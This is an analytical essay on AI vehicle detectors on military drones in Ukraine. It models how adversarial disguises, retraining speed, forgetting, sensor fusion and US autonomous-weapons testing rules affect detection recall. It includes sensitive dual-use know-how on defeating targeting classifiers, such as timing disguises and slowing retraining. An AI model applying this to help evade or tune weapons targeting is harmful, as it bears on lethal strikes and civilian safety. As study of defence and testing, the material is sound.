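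Physical disguises have other limits. A shell 8 metres long, 4.5 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, open at the front, needs about 87 square metres of metal. In 3 mm steel, that weighs about two tonnes without the frame. The crew also loses vision and mobility. Paint weighs almost nothing, but stripes make a truck more conspicuous. A realistic robustness test would therefore limit the materials, labour and loss of mobility a disguise involves, but not how much it changes the pixels.

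Costs also determine how well each side can keep up. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) writes the payoff to either side as:

Utility = −I − O + TR

Painting needs little preparation, but the work must be repeated for every truck. Retraining takes more work at the start, but copying the new model to another drone takes little. If painting a truck took four hours, painting 1,000 would take 4,000 hours, while labelling 3,000 pictures for retraining would take about 50. Painting five trucks would take only 20 hours, less than the labelling. Developers therefore have the advantage against common disguises, while Russian workshops have it when every vehicle looks different.

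### How much the speed of updates matters

A simple model can roughly quantify the race. Suppose a new variant, such as a shell design or paint scheme, appears every T days, replaces the previous one and immediately makes up a share s of all vehicles. The detector has a recall of r₀ on variants it knows and r₁ on the new one. It takes D days to get an updated detector into use, after which recall on the new variant also rises to r₀.

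Before the update, overall recall is (1 − s)r₀ + s·r₁, which is the same as r₀ − s(r₀ − r₁). Afterwards it is r₀. The lower value lasts for D of every T days, or the whole time if D is longer than T. Average recall is therefore:

R = r₀ − s(r₀ − r₁) × min(D, T)/T

Suppose r₀ = 0.80, r₁ = 0.30, s = 0.4 and T = 60. These values and all others used with the formula below are invented. Overall recall falls to 0.60 whenever a new variant appears, and the average depends on how long recall stays at that level.

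| Days to update (D) | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.70 |
| 60 or more | 0.60 |

If D is 60 or more, each update arrives after the variant it was meant to recognise has gone. In reality, old variants linger, so a late update would still help. New variants also spread gradually. If the new variant's share rose steadily from zero to 0.4 over the 60 days, average recall would be almost 0.80 with ten-day updates and 0.70 with 60-day ones.

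D is at least as long as it takes to collect enough pictures. If developers need n labelled sightings of the new variant and k arrive each day, D is at least n/k days. For example, suppose they need 200 sightings and analysts label 50 vehicles of all kinds a day. The following table assumes every other step is instant.

| Share of vehicles (s) | New sightings a day (k) | Minimum D | Average recall, all vehicles | Average recall, new variant |
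|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 10 days | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 40 days | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 80 days | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Rare variants take longest to learn but affect the fewest vehicles. These two effects nearly cancel out here, so overall recall is almost the same in all three cases, even though the detector never learns the rarest variant before it disappears. If 25 sightings were enough, which is conceivable given what Dutch researchers achieved with eight photographs of each vehicle type, the rarest variant would take only ten days to learn.

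A good disguise can also delay the retraining that would defeat it. If analysts find new vehicles only through the detector's alerts, and it detects 30% of them, sightings fall from 20 a day to six. D rises from 10 days to 33, and average recall falls from 0.77 to 0.69.

So far T has been fixed, which suits changes that have nothing to do with the detector. If Russian units instead keep a disguise until retraining defeats it and then take R days to introduce another, T becomes D + R. With R = 20, average recall is 0.73 for ten-day updates and 0.76 for five-day ones. The faster updates would have raised it to 0.77 if new variants had kept arriving every 30 days, but here they also make the next disguise arrive sooner. Repainting, the response that Humphreys expected, might take only five days, and average recall with ten-day updates would then be 0.67.

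### What an update can make worse

The formula assumes that an update improves recall on the new variant without changing recall on other vehicles. But a neural network uses the same weights to recognise all its classes, so training it on turtle tanks can make it worse at recognising bare ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If an update raises recall on the new variant by g and lowers it on all other vehicles by f, overall recall improves only if s·g > (1 − s)·f. For a variant that makes up 10% of vehicles, a loss of less than six percentage points on the others cancels a gain of 50 points. Including older pictures in the training data limits forgetting, and the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found is a reason to include vehicles that have disappeared from the front, since they may return.

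Broader classes also tend to produce more false alerts. Suppose a day of video contains 500 metal roofs and two turtle tanks, and a detector trained to recognise shells mistakes 2% of the roofs for tanks. It raises ten false alerts and at most two correct ones. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. In the spam experiment, the filter that allowed for the spammer's tricks blocked no ordinary emails, while the original filter blocked two. Because the spammer disguised nearly all spam, an email that looked like undisguised spam was more likely to be legitimate.

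Time in storage adds to D. If developers finish an update in ten days and a drone then spends four weeks in storage, D is 38 days for that drone. With the original values, its average recall is 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a central server that receives the update at once. Two drones over the same road may give different results for the same truck, so the operators need to know which model version each one carries.

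Testing also adds to D. In the original example, each extra day lowers average recall by a third of a percentage point, so three days of testing lower it by one point. Suppose that one update in 20 is faulty and lowers recall by 30 percentage points for the remaining 50 days before the next variant. Such faults would lower recall by 1.25 points on average, so three days of testing would raise it overall if they caught more than 80% of the faults. This calculation counts only missed targets. False alerts that could lead to civilian deaths are a stronger reason to test.

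### Cues that are harder to disguise

Developers can also try to raise r₁, so that a new disguise does less damage before they retrain the model. With 60-day updates, raising r₁ from 0.30 to 0.50 increases average recall from 0.60 to 0.68. With ten-day updates, the gain is only about 0.01. The cues most likely to help are those an opponent can't easily change, which are also the cues to favour under strategic classification.

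Motion is one cue that can reveal a disguised vehicle. Software can align successive frames to cancel out the drone's own movement, then mark anything that still moves. At 30 frames a second, a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves 37 cm between frames, or about 1.5 pixels if each pixel covers 24 cm, whatever colour the truck is. Supply trucks have to move to be useful, though they can stop when they hear a drone. A motion detector can't tell an army truck from a farmer's, so it is more useful for directing attention than for choosing targets.

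Engine heat is another such cue, although sheet metal can hide it for a while and thermal cameras make drones more expensive.

Combining sensors helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a daylight detector finds 50% of striped trucks and a thermal one finds 60%. If their misses are independent, together they find 80% of the trucks (1 − 0.5 × 0.4). A thick net could defeat both at once, and the second sensor would then add much less. Accepting an alert from either sensor also lets through the false alerts of both. Requiring both to agree would remove many of these, but would find only 30% of the trucks.

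A person can recognise a striped truck without retraining, and each correction they make provides a label for the model's next update. Dalvi and colleagues expected that systems facing an adversary would always need regular human intervention, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. But people can't watch every feed closely, and a human check gives little protection if the operator sees only the vehicles the software has already found.

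### Is fast retraining a form of robustness?

One view is that the whole system should be judged, including the people who collect pictures and the process that turns them into a new model. The Pentagon's testing office took this view of military software in general in a keynote presentation published by SERC (2024), an American systems engineering research centre. The office predicted that the advantage in future conflicts would go to the side that could fix and improve its software most rapidly and reliably.

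The formula supports this view if updates are fast enough. With the original values for everything else, a sturdy detector that recognises 60% of vehicles in any new disguise but never improves on them has an average recall of 0.72. A fragile detector that starts at 30% but gets updates does better if those updates take less than 24 days. Failing on a new disguise also doesn't prove that a model has a poor concept of a tank, since professional armour analysts couldn't agree whether the "Scorpion" was a T-62 or an MT-LB.

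The opposing view is that a model which needs so much retraining never learned the features that define a vehicle. Someone who has seen a few trucks will recognise one in zebra stripes at once. If a detector needs thousands of new pictures to do the same, it had probably learned colours and backgrounds that happened to appear with trucks. Retraining then adds stripes to the cues it uses, and the next pattern defeats it again. Average recall also overstates how useful such a model is, because Russian commanders can choose when to reveal a disguise. If they save it for one large assault, the detector's recall on the disguised vehicles during that assault is 0.30.

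If retraining teaches a detector something general about vehicles, its recall on disguises it hasn't yet been trained on should rise over time, perhaps from 0.30 to 0.45 and then 0.60. For a detector that only memorises disguises, that recall should stay near 0.30. The black bars that Stein and colleagues used offer some evidence of general learning, since they helped with camouflage they didn't resemble, but most of the performance loss remained.

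Both views can be right for different uses. An analyst who searches video over several weeks can reasonably judge a detector by its average recall, so fast updates provide much of the benefit of robustness. First-day performance matters more for a drone that attacks without a person watching, because a later update cannot undo a strike on the wrong vehicle.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

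A detector updated every ten days goes through about 36 versions a year, so the approval of one version is weak evidence about the version in use a few months later. American rules address this problem directly. They don't bind Ukraine, but they are an example of how such models could be approved.

Directive 3000.09 (DoD, 2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires fast retraining. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". They must also test later changes, using automated tools where feasible, to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

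Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. A routine update doesn't require another review, but officials must review the weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside what they approved. If the first approval covered military trucks in any paint, developers could retrain the model to recognise striped trucks without another review, though they would still have to test the result. Weapons for which an operator selects each target don't need the senior review, so a drone that uses only lock-on would not need it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

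These rules may already have changed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing protocols into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon's new AI strategy aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers" in several areas, including testing.

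Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue after the weapon enters service. Testers need an independent set of images that the developers never see. The set should include some examples unlike the training data and grow over time. Keeping the images secret matters more when there are many versions of the model. If 20 versions each have a true recall of 70%, make independent errors and are tested on the same 100 vehicles, the best one will score about 79% by luck alone.

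Reserving images for testing also slows the developers down. If testers keep a quarter of 20 daily sightings, developers need about 13 days instead of ten to collect 200. When a disguise appears on only a few vehicles, testers and developers may have to compete for the same images. Testers could accept less certainty and approve the update only for uses in which a person checks each alert.

The manual also calls for automated regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one could. Testers can run a new detector on thousands of stored pictures of bare tanks, ordinary trucks and civilian cars in minutes, so this adds little to D. A new version may fail even if the last one passed because, according to the manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Testers also need to consider how compressing a model for different hardware affects it,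 since a version that works well on a server may do worse on a drone's small computer.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not match operational performance, and recommends revising the measures as testers learn more. For instance, a detector might find more of the striped trucks in stored pictures, but identify them too late in flight for an operator to choose one.

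The manual requires test organisations to support monitoring after deployment, detect changes in the incoming data promptly and be able to restore an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Ukraine could restore an earlier version on a central server within minutes, but someone would have to find and reload every drone at the front that carried the faulty one.
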